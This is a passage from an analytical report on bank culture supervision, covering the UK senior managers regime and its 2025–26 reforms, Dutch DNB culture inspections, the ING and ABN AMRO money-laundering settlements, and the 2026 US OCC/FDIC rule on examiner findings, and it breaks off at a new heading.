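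Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA supervises. But a sample of 120 is large enough for a rough estimate, and the response rate was high. The bigger weakness is that the respondents were in charge of the regime at their firms and were answering their own regulator. The PRA itself advised caution because of the latter.

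It also cited an independent survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body. The share who believed senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason to flatter a regulator, but more firms joined the survey over those years and it had no comparison group outside the regime, so the rise may have had other causes.

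The PRA's figures on what firms actually did are less encouraging:

- **Discipline.** Firms must notify the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years it received 16 notifications about senior managers, who held some 7,850 roles between them.
- **Pay.** Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events for which they had cut a responsible person's bonus. The PRA could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.
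- **Approvals.** In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications, and firms withdrew 98. It interviewed about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected one.

Some of those withdrawals probably came after the PRA hinted that it had doubts. The published numbers do not separate these from withdrawals by candidates who changed their minds.

### How often regulators act

The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020. Most of the cases it had concluded involved standards that predated the regime. The FCA had opened 34 investigations under the regime by September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. Those figures came from an information request by the consultancy Bovill. By April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers,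 Macfarlanes reports.

GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that Bovill still found only one completed enforcement action when it made a later request. That was the £642,430 fine that both regulators imposed in 2018 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The fine on Abarca followed in 2023. The law firm Linklaters calculates that the number of open FCA investigations into senior managers equals only about 0.02% of the number of filled senior management roles.

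Regulators have since pursued executives who withheld information. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a substantial penalty against Staley in a separate case about his candour towards the FCA. *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes a trend towards such cases. Withholding information is probably easier to prove than poor management, because the regulator can compare what executives knew with what they disclosed.

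The small number of penalties could mean that the threat is enough to make executives careful, or that they have little to fear. The PRA reported in 2020 that firms' early nervousness had faded as they got used to the regime, which fits either explanation.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government and both regulators set out to halve the regime's administrative burden without weakening individual accountability. The FCA (2025) reported that responses to an earlier discussion paper showed wide support for the regime and its aims.

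The finance ministry received 58 responses to its own consultation, mostly from firms and trade bodies. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (HM Treasury, 2026) reports that large firms complained that annual certification meant thousands of assessments and that the certificate had become a formality. Several also said that individual accountability put off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. A minority feared that standards among less senior staff would slip if certification were no longer set out in legislation.

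The first changes, between April and July 2026, were minor. The larger ones depend on a bill that would remove much of the detail from statute and let the regulators set it in their own rules. On 22 October 2026 the regulators published their plans for using that freedom.

The phase two proposals would abolish certification. The FCA expects this to save firms £133 million a year, according to the law firm Katten in *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). That is more than half of the total expected saving of £230 million, which would cut compliance costs of £434.5 million by about 53%. The PRA would still require banks to take reasonable steps to ensure that people of good repute and integrity do the jobs that now need a certificate, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026).

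The change that matters most for culture is to the approval of senior managers. Regulators would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and board chairs, but for several other roles the bank would check the candidate itself and notify the regulators. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists these roles as the chairs of the board's risk, audit, pay and nomination committees, the senior independent director and the head of internal audit. People in these roles are supposed to challenge the executives, and CBA's audit and risk committees had done too little of this. The change would make it easier for a chief executive who prefers an undemanding audit chair to get one appointed.

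The PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for approval, according to The Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Lawyers have warned that the change could let in "bad apples", Law360 reports in *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. But notified managers would have the same duties as approved ones, and both regulators could still insist on approval in exceptional cases. The loss of protection also depends on how many unsuitable candidates the regulators now turn away informally, a number they do not publish.

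Banks would have to keep their statements and maps up to date but would no longer send revised versions to the regulators. This would save paperwork, but after a failure, a map the regulator already holds is better evidence than one the bank produces later. The FCA would also abolish a catch-all role for executives whose responsibilities fit no other category. Abarca held that role, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Banks would have to give the role's duties to other senior managers, who might be further from the work.

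The FCA accepts that its proposals could introduce risk and has asked whether to keep parts of certification, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026). Both consultations close on 22 January 2027. The regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June and apply them about six months later, if Parliament passes the bill in time. By late November 2026, the bill had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

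## What the evidence shows about bank conduct, 2015 to 2026

Supervisors examine culture because they expect banks to behave better as a result. That expectation combines four claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- Inspectors can detect real problems in how a board or department works.
- Boards change their behaviour after an inspection.
- The bank then treats customers better and breaks the law less often.
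- Fewer banks fail or do serious harm.

Detection of problems and changes in the boardroom are easier to study than better conduct or prevented failures, because inspectors and directors can describe what they saw. Effects on conduct and failures could take years to appear, and many things besides supervision affect both.

### The consultancy evaluation of 2015

DNB summarised the earliest evaluation in its 2015 handbook. A Dutch consultancy, which DNB describes as independent, consulted board members of nine financial institutions, leading experts and other interested parties, including the finance ministry. Their reactions were positive overall. The consultancy found the supervision professional and respectful and called the method original and effective. The experts unanimously approved of the method, and the consultancy reported particular appreciation for how DNB turned "soft" matters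 into measurable variables.

The nine institutions correspond to about a sixth of the inspections DNB had carried out by then, and DNB does not explain how the consultancy chose them. Their directors could judge whether the inspectors were respectful and whether the findings seemed fair, although they were commenting on a supervisor with power over their careers. The experts could judge whether the method followed psychological research. But these judgements do not show whether the institutions' conduct improved, and DNB reports no measure of conduct from the evaluation. "Effective" probably meant that the method produced clear findings and recommendations, which could still be wrong.

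DNB credited its inspections with changes in decision-making. It also observed that boards increasingly treated culture change as their own job rather than the personnel department's, and that they spent more effort on making changes and less on planning them. These observations support the claim that boards change, but DNB gives no figures for them.

### What supervisors and bankers said in interviews

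Conley and colleagues provide the fullest outside account of how people experienced the inspections. In 25 interviews, averaging about an hour, they asked each person what the inspections had been like, how well they worked and how DNB could improve them. The interviewees chose what else to discuss, so the issues in the article are ones they thought important.

The sample was not random, so the researchers did not calculate how common each opinion was. Several bankers refused to take part without giving a reason, and at one large bank the executive board discussed the request first. The researchers recognised that those who refused may have had the worst experiences, which would make the industry's reaction look more favourable than it was. But inspections that forced banks to take unwelcome steps might also have been among the more effective.

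DNB's staff believed that their work at least made bankers stop and think about their culture, and several compared it to holding up a mirror. The researchers gathered from the interviews that most inspections were fairly uneventful and uncovered few serious problems that needed major remedies. This is hard to reconcile with DNB's 2015 statement that more than half of the boards it had assessed had serious cultural problems. DNB may have called a problem serious even when a modest remedy was enough. Still, the difference shows how much any count of serious problems depends on the inspectors' definition of one.

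The researchers also heard about two cases of resistance. In one, a board member was openly angry about DNB's report, but two years later the institution had made the proposed changes. In the other, DNB returned to find that little had changed and that people still resented the inspection.

The bankers disagreed about the value of DNB's inspections. One disliked DNB's remarks about their leadership style but found them very useful. Others thought the inspection had no effect, in some cases because it only confirmed their belief that their culture was healthy. One banker, asked whether any programme of this kind could work, answered "No". Several said they would have taken culture seriously even without DNB, because of the financial crisis and the public's distrust of banks. If so, DNB's work does not fully explain the changes at their institutions.

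Lawyers, consultants and recruiters who advised the banks had less at stake, though they depended on banks for business. One had seen the culture change at several banks and thought supervisory boards in particular now did their job differently. Another saw no evidence yet that the supervision worked, and thought the changes they had noticed in two banks' boardrooms came from worry about public opinion. The advisers also raised the possibility that boards would stop thinking for themselves and wait for DNB to tell them what to do. The researchers did not find this among the bankers they met, several of whom had their own ideas about culture.

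Conley and colleagues concluded that the response had been generally positive but the tangible effect "remains unproven". They had not designed their study to measure effectiveness, and they thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions. Their interviews are reasonable evidence that some boards changed, since supervisors, bankers and advisers all described examples, but not of how the banks treated customers or whether they complied with the law.

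#### Whether the method depends on Dutch habits

The researchers also doubted that the method would work outside the Netherlands. Interviewees repeatedly described Dutch business as "horizontal", meaning people settle matters together with little regard for rank, and mentioned *polder*, a Dutch word for a discussion aimed at consensus. Directors used to such discussions may accept criticism from a junior inspector more easily than directors elsewhere. Interviewees said business in Britain and America, and in other parts of continental Europe, did not work this way.

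Nine of the 19 banks in DNB's 2023 review were foreign, but DNB did not report their results separately. The review therefore shows that inspectors could apply the method at foreign banks, but not whether it worked as well there.

### The money-laundering settlements of ING and ABN AMRO

Two criminal settlements are the strongest evidence that DNB's supervision did not reliably prevent misconduct. In September 2018 ING, one of the largest Dutch banks, agreed to pay €775 million for failing to stop clients from laundering money. This included a €675 million fine and the €100 million that the bank had saved by employing too few compliance staff, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018).

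Between 2010 and 2016, clients used ING accounts in the Netherlands to launder hundreds of millions of euros. One client, a women's underwear trader, laundered about €150 million. ING's monitoring system flagged the payments, but the bank dismissed the alerts with almost no investigation. The bank had also limited the number of alerts the system produced, partly because it was short of staff.

Most of this conduct took place after culture supervision began. ING had known about the weaknesses since at least 2010, so its failures began before DNB's first inspections, but they continued for about five years afterwards.

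ABN AMRO's case is clearer, because the entire period under investigation, 2014 to 2020, came after DNB started its inspections. The bank settled for €480 million in April 2021, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ABN AMRO pays EUR 480 million on account of serious shortcomings* (2021). Of this, €300 million was a fine and €180 million was for unlawful gains (Insurance Journal, 2021). In one case, a client whom the bank had known to be involved in fraud since 1995 opened a new account in 2014 and received a neutral risk rating.

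#### Culture as a cause

The causes the prosecutors identified resemble the problems that culture inspectors look for. At ING, the prosecutors named "business over compliance" as one of the main reasons for the failures. Three divisions shared responsibility for complying with the money-laundering law, and none had a complete view. The prosecutors therefore held the organisation responsible rather than particular managers.

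At ABN AMRO, people sometimes presented matters more favourably than the facts justified, assuming they would solve them in the course of normal business. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service also found that the managing board had said money was no problem but had not set a budget, so employees had to request funds for each investment. Culture was only one of several causes. A merger had left the bank with fragmented computer systems, its policies were unclear, and it was short of staff. The board also seemed preoccupied with other things, including a stock market listing in 2015 and then its own reorganisation.

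The prosecutors investigated individuals in the ABN AMRO case too, but later dropped the cases against all four former directors, according to ABN AMRO.

#### Problems that everyone knew about

ING and ABN AMRO both received many warnings. DNB repeatedly warned ING and took formal measures against it. DNB fined ABN AMRO in 2013, ordered it in 2015 to comply or pay a penalty, and gave it a formal instruction in 2019. ABN AMRO's compliance and audit departments reported shortcomings to both of the bank's boards almost continuously, and from 2016 the supervisory board also noted them.

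ABN AMRO responded with repair programmes from late 2014, which mainly put client files in order. When they ended, the bank still had significant shortcomings. In 2018 most of its checks on clients did not fully comply with the law. In 2019 the bank moved this work into a central unit, which had about 3,000 staff by the end of 2020. The prosecutors thought it should have done this earlier.

As at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the main problem was that the bank did not fix known failings. A supervisor can therefore correctly identify a bank's failings for years without improving its conduct.

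It is not publicly known whether DNB's culture inspectors had examined either bank. They had probably examined at least one, because by 2015 most of DNB's inspections were of large and important institutions. If they did, either they missed the attitudes the prosecutors later described, or the bank did not change enough in response. If they examined neither, DNB overlooked two banks that its other supervisors had repeatedly warned when it chose which institutions to inspect.

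The settlements do not show that the inspections were useless, because the inspections may have prevented misconduct at other banks, or shortened it at these two, in ways that nobody can measure. DNB's programme grew out of the department that dealt with money laundering and aimed to protect the integrity of institutions as well as their finances, so the objection that boardroom inspections had a different purpose from checks on client files is weak.

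### DNB's 2023 review

DNB's review of 19 banks covers examinations from 2015 onwards. DNB usually examined the executive or supervisory board, but sometimes also commercial teams, middle managers or control functions. It found improvements and persistent problems in every part of its iceberg model:

| Part of the model | Improvements | Persistent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Most banks had tried to improve their process, for example through better information and risk analysis | At half the banks the process was still a problem, and about half involved control functions too little |
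| Leadership | At about half, employees saw senior managers as role models | At the other half they saw little good example; half of top teams did not reflect regularly |
| Communication | At some, staff felt free to disagree about the work | Most left little room to talk about cooperation, doubts or feelings |
| Group dynamics | Slightly under half of top teams worked on their relations with one another | More than half lacked cohesion, and almost a third handled disagreement badly |
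| Mindset | At some, shared values motivated people and made them more willing to change | Half had too favourable a view of their own risk culture, and most were too eager for quick results |

Some of the problems would be hard to find in a bank's documents. One bank gave risk management a high priority on paper, but its top managers paid attention only to commercial successes. They didn't mention it when employees turned down business as too risky, so staff concluded that sales mattered more. At another bank, senior managers thought they were "invincible" at risk management and saw little reason to look for improvements.

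DNB also found that supervisory boards tended to step into conflicts late and remove one or two executives without asking how the rest of the group had contributed. In most cases the problems returned, so departures from a board are weak evidence that supervision has succeeded.

#### Two banks over several years

The best evidence in the review concerns two banks that DNB examined several times. At first, both showed little self-reflection, habitually blamed outsiders for their problems, and had teams in which people did not feel safe making mistakes. Both also had problems with the integrity of their clients.

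At Bank A, leaders became more aware of the example they set, and the two boards discussed their own part in the bank's problems. But a heavy workload and pressure to meet targets still led people to act before they understood a problem, and many felt misunderstood by outsiders, especially the supervisor. At Bank B, managers looked harder for root causes and tried to make it safer to voice doubts. But they still concentrated on tasks and results, and tended to plan cultural change like a technical project.

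Following the same bank over time is better than comparing two groups of banks, because much about the bank stays the same. But both banks replaced leaders and changed their structure and strategy during those years, and any of these changes could have caused the improvements. DNB also does not report whether the banks became better at keeping out dishonest clients, so even these two cases are evidence about behaviour inside the banks rather than about their conduct.

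#### Selection and the missing comparison group

DNB chose most of the 19 banks because it was already worried about them, so the results cannot show how common these problems were across the industry. Choosing banks this way also makes improvement look more impressive than it is, because banks picked at a bad moment tend to improve even if nobody intervenes.

Suppose each of 100 banks has a one-in-five chance of a bad year, whatever happened the year before. A supervisor inspects the 20 banks that are having a bad year. The next year, only about four of them will have another. The other 16 will seem to have improved, although the inspections did nothing. Problems at real banks last longer than this, so the effect is smaller, but DNB's figures do not rule it out.

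DNB had no comparison group of similar banks without inspections, which would have dealt with this problem. Instead it compared the banks with its experience from 2010 to 2015, when it had also examined insurers, pension funds and trust offices. In an online summary, DNB quotes its researchers as saying that the long-term study lets them draw comparisons over several years. But in the review itself, DNB accepts that it can compare organisations only to a certain extent, because it adapts each examination to the institution.

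DNB also attributes the growing interest in culture partly to society's higher expectations, including demands for sustainability. Those expectations alone might have led banks to set up culture departments and put culture on board agendas.

Finally, DNB was judging its own work. Its staff did the examinations and decided what counted as progress, and Melanie de Waal, who wrote the review with one colleague, had also written a chapter of the 2015 handbook. But DNB published many unfavourable findings and admitted that supervisors might have made some problems worse. The review is therefore more convincing about the remaining problems than about DNB's part in the improvements.

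### Australia before and after 2018

Australia's record is more public but no easier to interpret. CBA had been slow to fix serious audit findings before 2018, but its reviewer concluded in 2026 that its reforms had lasted. APRA was still finding the same kinds of weakness at ANZ years after imposing the first capital add-on. These cases suggest that pressure from a supervisor can help change a bank but is not always enough.

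Comparing the number of scandals before and after 2018 is a poor way to judge whether bank conduct improved, because many scandals come to light late. AUSTRAC sued Westpac in November 2019, but largely over conduct that predated the 2019 culture measures, so the case is weak evidence that those measures failed.

Australia also lacks a comparison group. Within about 18 months, the largest banks went through a Royal Commission, came under a new accountability regime, assessed their own cultures and received capital add-ons. Every large bank went through most of these changes, so researchers cannot separate the effect of APRA's work on culture from the effects of the others. APRA's staff surveys do not solve the problem, because they provide no industry-wide figures from before the inquiry.

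### Research on culture and bankers' behaviour

Researchers can study whether culture influences behaviour even if nobody has measured the effect of the inspections. Conley and colleagues describe an experiment that Alain Cohn and others published in the journal *Nature* in 2014. The participants were 128 employees of an international bank, with an average of 11.5 years in the industry. Each tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They could earn $20 for each head or each tail, depending on their experimental condition, so they had a reason to lie.

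Before tossing the coin, one group answered questions about their jobs and the other answered unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched. The group asked unrelated questions reported winning 51.6% of tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reports. The group asked about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. People from other industries did not become less honest when reminded of their work.

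This experiment had the comparison group that the studies of supervision lack, so it is better evidence of cause and effect. But it measured small lies told in a game by employees of one bank. Researchers who later repeated the test with bankers elsewhere did not find the same effect. The original result also does not show that an inspector could change the culture behind it.

Higher profits may even reflect a culture that encourages misconduct. In a 2011 analysis cited by Conley and colleagues, Hartnell, Ou and Kinicki combined earlier studies and found that companies with market-oriented cultures did better financially. They linked this success to competitiveness and aggressiveness, which can also encourage cheating. A link between culture and profit would therefore not show that supervisors are encouraging the right culture. Researchers need to measure conduct directly to test that.

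### How to test the effect on conduct

The ECB could run a fair test, because it supervises more than a hundred large banks and does not have enough specialists to give them all a Dutch-style inspection at once. It would immediately inspect the banks with urgent problems, then pair the rest by size, type of business and past record. In each pair, a coin toss would decide which bank had its inspection now and which waited three years. All the banks would remain under ordinary supervision.

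Because chance would decide the order, the two groups should be similar on average, including in the number of banks that were going to improve anyway. The ECB would compare conduct in the two groups after three years, just before inspecting the second group.

#### What to measure

The results should not depend on the inspectors' opinion of their own work, or on how hard anyone looked for problems. An inspected bank might report more breaches only because its staff had become more willing to admit them, and counting reported breaches would then make a successful inspection look like a failure.

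A better method would be to have outside reviewers check a random sample of client files at every bank, without knowing which banks had been inspected. They could calculate how often each bank had missed obvious signs of money laundering or taken too long to report them. They could also sample customer complaints and serious audit findings, and record how long the bank took to fix each problem and whether the fix worked. They would date each breach by when it happened.

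#### How many banks it would take

The number of banks needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they are looking for a difference of half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely banks' scores vary. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the conventional 5% level of significance, they would need:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63 banks in each group

Fewer banks would be enough if the reviewers also measured each bank at the start. If banks' first and last scores had a correlation of 0.6, the number needed in each group would fall from 63 to about 40, or 63 × (1 − 0.6²). The ECB could reach the total of 80 as long as no more than about 28 of the 108 banks it reviewed in 2026 need urgent inspections. At DNB's rate of up to one specialist-year per inspection, the first 40 inspections would occupy about 13 specialists for three years.

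Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many banks, or about 160 in each group. The ECB would then have to include smaller banks that national authorities supervise.

Testing whether inspections prevent disasters would be much harder, because disasters are rare. Suppose one bank in five would commit a serious breach within five years, and inspections cut this to one in ten. Researchers would need about 200 banks in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of banks would fail within ten years and inspections cut that to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 in each group, which is more than any experiment on large banks could include.

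To find out whether inspections prevent bank failures, researchers would have to combine the experiment, which would show whether inspections improve conduct, with a separate study of whether banks with poor conduct fail more often. APRA already has survey results for 61 institutions, which it could compare with their later breaches and losses. But if APRA had successfully intervened at the institutions with the worst scores, the scores would seem less predictive than they were.

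#### Practical objections

A supervisor may be reluctant to delay an inspection that it thinks would help. That is a good reason to exclude urgent cases, but the results would then apply only to banks without urgent problems. When there are too few inspectors, some of those banks have to wait anyway, and choosing which ones at random is fair.

Banks in the waiting group might also copy what they heard from inspected banks or hire former inspectors. This would make the two groups more alike and the inspections look less effective than they were. The ECB could publish averages for each group without revealing which banks took part.

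A supervisor unwilling to choose banks at random could give every bank a risk score in advance and inspect all those above a fixed threshold. Researchers would then compare banks just above the threshold with banks just below it, which should be similar in other ways. This would require many more banks than random selection, because only those near the threshold are useful for the comparison. The supervisor would also have to follow the score even when its staff disagreed.

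## Objections to supervising culture, and the narrowing of 2025 and 2026

Nobody has shown that culture inspections make banks behave better, so supervisors have to defend the practice on other grounds. Both bankers and supervisors have raised objections, many of which appear in *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of views from past and present supervisors and financial executives. Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve from 2017 to 2021, chaired the study, and Starling Insights released the full report in April 2026 (Winokur, 2026, *Not Only a Corporate Matter*).

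Stephen Scott edits Starling Insights and is the founder and chief executive of the company behind it, Starling Trust Sciences. His summary calls for new data-driven measures of culture, and his company, which specialises in the subject, stands to gain if regulators agree. He writes that all the contributors accepted culture as a proper concern for supervisors, but some were more doubtful than that suggests.

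### A standard nobody has defined

People should be able to find out what the law requires of them before an official penalises them for falling short. A bank can check its capital ratio against a known minimum before its supervisor does, but it has no such measure or minimum for its culture. Dutch bankers complained that they did not know what DNB was looking for. One supervisor told Starling Insights that when firms were asked how they measured good conduct, they often replied by asking how the supervisor defined culture.

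Carolyn Rogers, senior deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, writes in the report that supervisors use the word "culture" to mean different things, often in the same discussion. Several contributors to Starling Insights described risk culture as one part of a firm's wider culture, while another used the term for the limits on risk that a board sets. Inspectors who start from different definitions will look for different things, so a bank could satisfy one team and fail the next. A supervisor who uses words such as "integrity" and "inclusivity" can also seem to be imposing personal values on a private company.

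Supervisors can answer that recognising an unacceptable culture does not require defining a good one. A contributor to Starling Insights thought that many risk cultures were acceptable if they met a minimum standard, which depends on the bank's business. Specific questions can help to locate that minimum. Another contributor had asked boards what they would do with a trader who broke all his limits and lost $2 billion. They said they would fire him and call the police. If he had made $2 billion instead, they suggested a stern letter or withholding 10% of his bonus. A third contributor had seen a risk committee rate all but three of about 200 risks green, and concluded that managers told the board about problems only at the last minute.

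A bank could understand either criticism without a theory of culture. But it cannot know in advance from such examples exactly where the lower limit is. The ECB tried to put more in writing in its draft guide, which it later abandoned. Banks want to know what is expected of them, but they also want freedom to organise themselves, and a more exact standard leaves them less freedom.

### Perceptions as evidence

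A court can check a capital calculation more easily than a judgement about culture. Suppose a supervisor orders a bank to replace its chairman because directors told inspectors that he intimidated them, and the chairman appeals. The court cannot easily check whether the inspectors correctly interpreted a silence in the boardroom. DNB has colleagues from outside the team challenge its findings, but the bank takes no part in those sessions. Rogers accepts the difficulty and writes that supervisors must explain their findings in language that "boards can act on and courts can test".

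Scott's solution is to measure culture, and he objects strongly to a 2023 IMF paper that described risk management culture as non-quantifiable. But Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, has also said that nobody can quantify changes in incentives and behaviour, and DNB tried a metric and abandoned it. A contributor to Starling Insights more modestly suggested looking for patterns in whistleblowing reports, complaints, and the speed and quality of repairs. CBA would have done badly on repairs, because it had become slower at resolving serious audit issues.

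A court could test a figure for how quickly a bank fixes problems, but the supervisor would still need interviews to find out why the bank was slow. In practice, the supervisor should use perceptions to understand a problem and persuade the board, and base any legal order on documents and figures. DNB already relies mostly on persuasion, so this objection matters less often, but it matters most in the worst cases, where the board will not listen.

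#### The doubts of DNB's head of supervision

Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, is more cautious about culture than DNB was in its 2015 handbook. He told Starling Insights that he was "a little bit careful" about focusing on it too much. DNB had discussed assessing top management teams, including their personal styles and how board members interact. Maijoor was reluctant because a supervisor must connect its work clearly to its prudential powers and objectives, and he thought this was problematic in such assessments. Yet DNB's inspectors had been studying board members' interactions since 2011.

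Maijoor is still interested in behaviour, but he prefers to approach it through governance. For example, a chief executive who is also the dominant shareholder may discourage others from speaking up, and the members of an executive board may seem equal when the small print gives some more rights than others. Maijoor might privately tell a chief executive what he has noticed about how they run the board, but he thinks supervisors achieve most through their formal powers.

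Ownership and voting rights are documented, so a supervisor can defend findings about them more easily. But a chief executive can silence a board without owning any shares, and a supervisor who looked mainly at formal rights would probably miss this. DNB removed the word "culture" from the name of its expert unit, which is consistent with Maijoor's caution but does not prove that he was the reason.

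### Whether culture is the board's job

The best-known statement that supervisors should leave culture to boards comes from the Group of Thirty, an association of senior central bankers and financiers. The group's *Banking Conduct and Culture* (2015) says that supervisors and regulators "cannot determine culture", but that supervisors should monitor it. Rhodes (2018), who co-chaired the working group, repeated both points at a New York Fed conference. American Banker summed up the group's conclusion more strongly, as "Culture can't be regulated".

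There is a good argument for leaving culture to the board. Directors and managers decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss, and they are in the bank every day. If a supervisor designs the board's habits, directors may stop thinking for themselves, and they can blame the supervisor if the bank later fails. One contributor to Starling Insights had seen banks do only what regulators told them, and thought those banks fared badly in the long run. A supervisor who has helped to shape a board may also be slow to admit that the result is poor.

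The Group of Thirty based its report on more than 70 interviews in 16 countries. Several members of its working group were current or former bank executives, who had an interest in limiting supervisors' involvement, but others had been supervisors. The group still wanted supervisors to pay attention to culture, and found that the vast majority had no systematic approach to it. Of about 500 policy documents published since the crisis, only three had culture as their central subject. The group wanted supervisors to acquire more behavioural skills, test whether a board's own methods of overseeing culture worked, and intervene early when a bank neglected serious problems.

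It did not want supervisors to grade banks on their culture. DNB does that with its red, orange and green ratings, and APRA went further when it raised capital requirements partly because of culture. Both sides therefore want supervisors to examine culture, but they disagree about what supervisors may do with their findings.

DNB responds that it tells a board what has to improve and leaves the board to work out how. This keeps responsibility with the directors as long as inspectors accept solutions they would not have chosen. Wayne Byres, a former chair of APRA, argues in the summary from Starling Insights that it would be negligent to leave culture in the "too hard" basket. Avoiding culture would do little to protect supervisors from blame, because the public blames them when a bank fails whether or not they have examined its culture.

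### Performing for the inspector

People behave differently when an official is watching, and a board has good reason to show its supervisor a lively, respectful debate. One Dutch board settled its disagreements before DNB arrived. If other boards do the same, inspections will cost money and give supervisors false confidence in badly run banks. A contributor to Starling Insights partly blamed supervisors, saying that they describe bad cultures more clearly than good ones and that frustrated firms respond with "window-dressing".

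The best protection against rehearsed behaviour, such as a prepared board meeting, is to examine what the firm did before the inspectors announced their visit. Another contributor, who had worked on culture at FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, thought the most important indicator was how a firm reacts when things go wrong, especially when its most successful people are responsible. Bonus cuts and dismissals leave records. At CBA, the records showed that senior managers kept their full bonuses despite poor risk ratings.

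This protection weakens as banks learn the method. A board that expects inspectors to read its minutes will write them with inspectors in mind. Staff surveys are harder to fake because thousands of employees would have to cooperate, although managers can let them know which answers they want.

Supervisors also shape their work around how it will look to others. According to one contributor to Starling Insights, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, members of Congress discussed examiners' findings out of context to assign blame. An examiner who expects that treatment will want to complete every item on the checklist. The resulting file protects the examiner but may contain little about the danger to the bank.

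### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open issues

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their funds. According to Starling Insights, the bank had 31 open supervisory issues when it failed, most of them about governance and controls.

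Critics of culture supervision see this as a serious objection. Examiners had found many problems at the bank without help from psychologists, but their findings did not save it. DNB had likewise warned ING repeatedly, and APRA had warned CBA in 2015. If the problem is that supervisors don't act on what they know, a new way to find problems will only add to the number left unresolved.

The Federal Reserve had supervised the bank, and its own review found that examiners needed too much proof before they could escalate a concern and were reluctant to act against fast-growing banks. Janet Yellen, a former Fed chair, described the review in a 2026 speech that Winokur quotes. Elizabeth McCaul, formerly of the ECB's supervisory board, also thinks that hesitation holds supervisors back more than difficulty detecting problems does, and she attributes this hesitation to uncertainty, institutional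 incentives and fear of legal challenge. Maijoor has also seen the opposite fault, in which supervisors act very forcefully on minor points, and he worries that telling staff to be bolder would produce more of this.

Advocates reply that supervisors should examine their own culture too. That is sensible, but advocates who say this concede that inspecting banks is not enough. A better defence is that a culture inspection can explain why a bank does not fix its problems, which a longer list of problems cannot. The explanation is useful only if someone then forces the bank to change.

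The figure of 31 can also support the opposite policy. People who want supervisors to concentrate on finance, including American regulators, see a long list of governance issues as a distraction from the interest-rate risk that destroyed the bank.

### The American rule of August 2026

Two US agencies proposed a narrower approach in October 2025: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. They issued the final rule on 27 August 2026, according to the OCC bulletin *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). It applies from 2 November, the law firm Orrick reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join them but adopted comparable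 standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's client alert *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

The text of the rule, OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), tells examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process, documentation and other non-financial risks. It distinguishes three kinds of finding:

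| Finding | What examiners must establish | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | The bank acted imprudently, and this has caused material financial harm or is likely to cause it if it continues | Can justify formal enforcement, such as an order to stop |
| Matter requiring attention | The bank acted imprudently, and material financial harm has followed or is reasonably foreseeable; or the bank broke a banking law | The bank must correct it |
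| Supervisory observation | The bank has a weakness that meets neither test | The bank need not act |

Financial harm means damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts, but damage to reputation alone does not. Examiners must base their findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning". The riskier and more complex the bank, the less harm it takes to count as material.

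Supporters argued that examiners had strayed far from their purpose. The American Action Forum (2026), a think tank, says examiners used their discretion on matters with little or no bearing on a bank's core health, and issued nominally informal findings that worked like orders. One comment on the proposal held that regulators had been making policy privately, bank by bank, instead of through public rules. This is a fair criticism of any confidential supervision, including DNB's. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller, has said examiners' judgement remains indispensable but he wants to constrain how they use it.

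#### What would happen to a culture finding

If the directors of a profitable bank never contradicted the chief executive, DNB might give the bank an orange rating and press the board to change. An American examiner would have to show that the directors' silence was imprudent and that material financial harm was reasonably foreseeable before requiring a change. If no particular loan book or investment were in danger, the examiner could probably offer only an observation, which the board could ignore. If the chief executive had lent too much to one industry, the examiner could require the bank to reduce those loans, but would find it harder to require any change in the directors' behaviour, even though their silence had allowed the lending.

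Harm to customers can also fall below the threshold. CBA's refunds for unsuitable credit card insurance came to only about 0.1% of a year's profit. Under the American rule, such a case would count only if it broke the law. Even then, the two agencies do not issue these findings for breaches of federal consumer finance law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because Congress gave that work to another regulator. Breaches of money-laundering law can qualify, for example if they are systemic. But the breach must already have happened, whereas DNB wants to change the behaviour that leads to one.

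#### What critics answered

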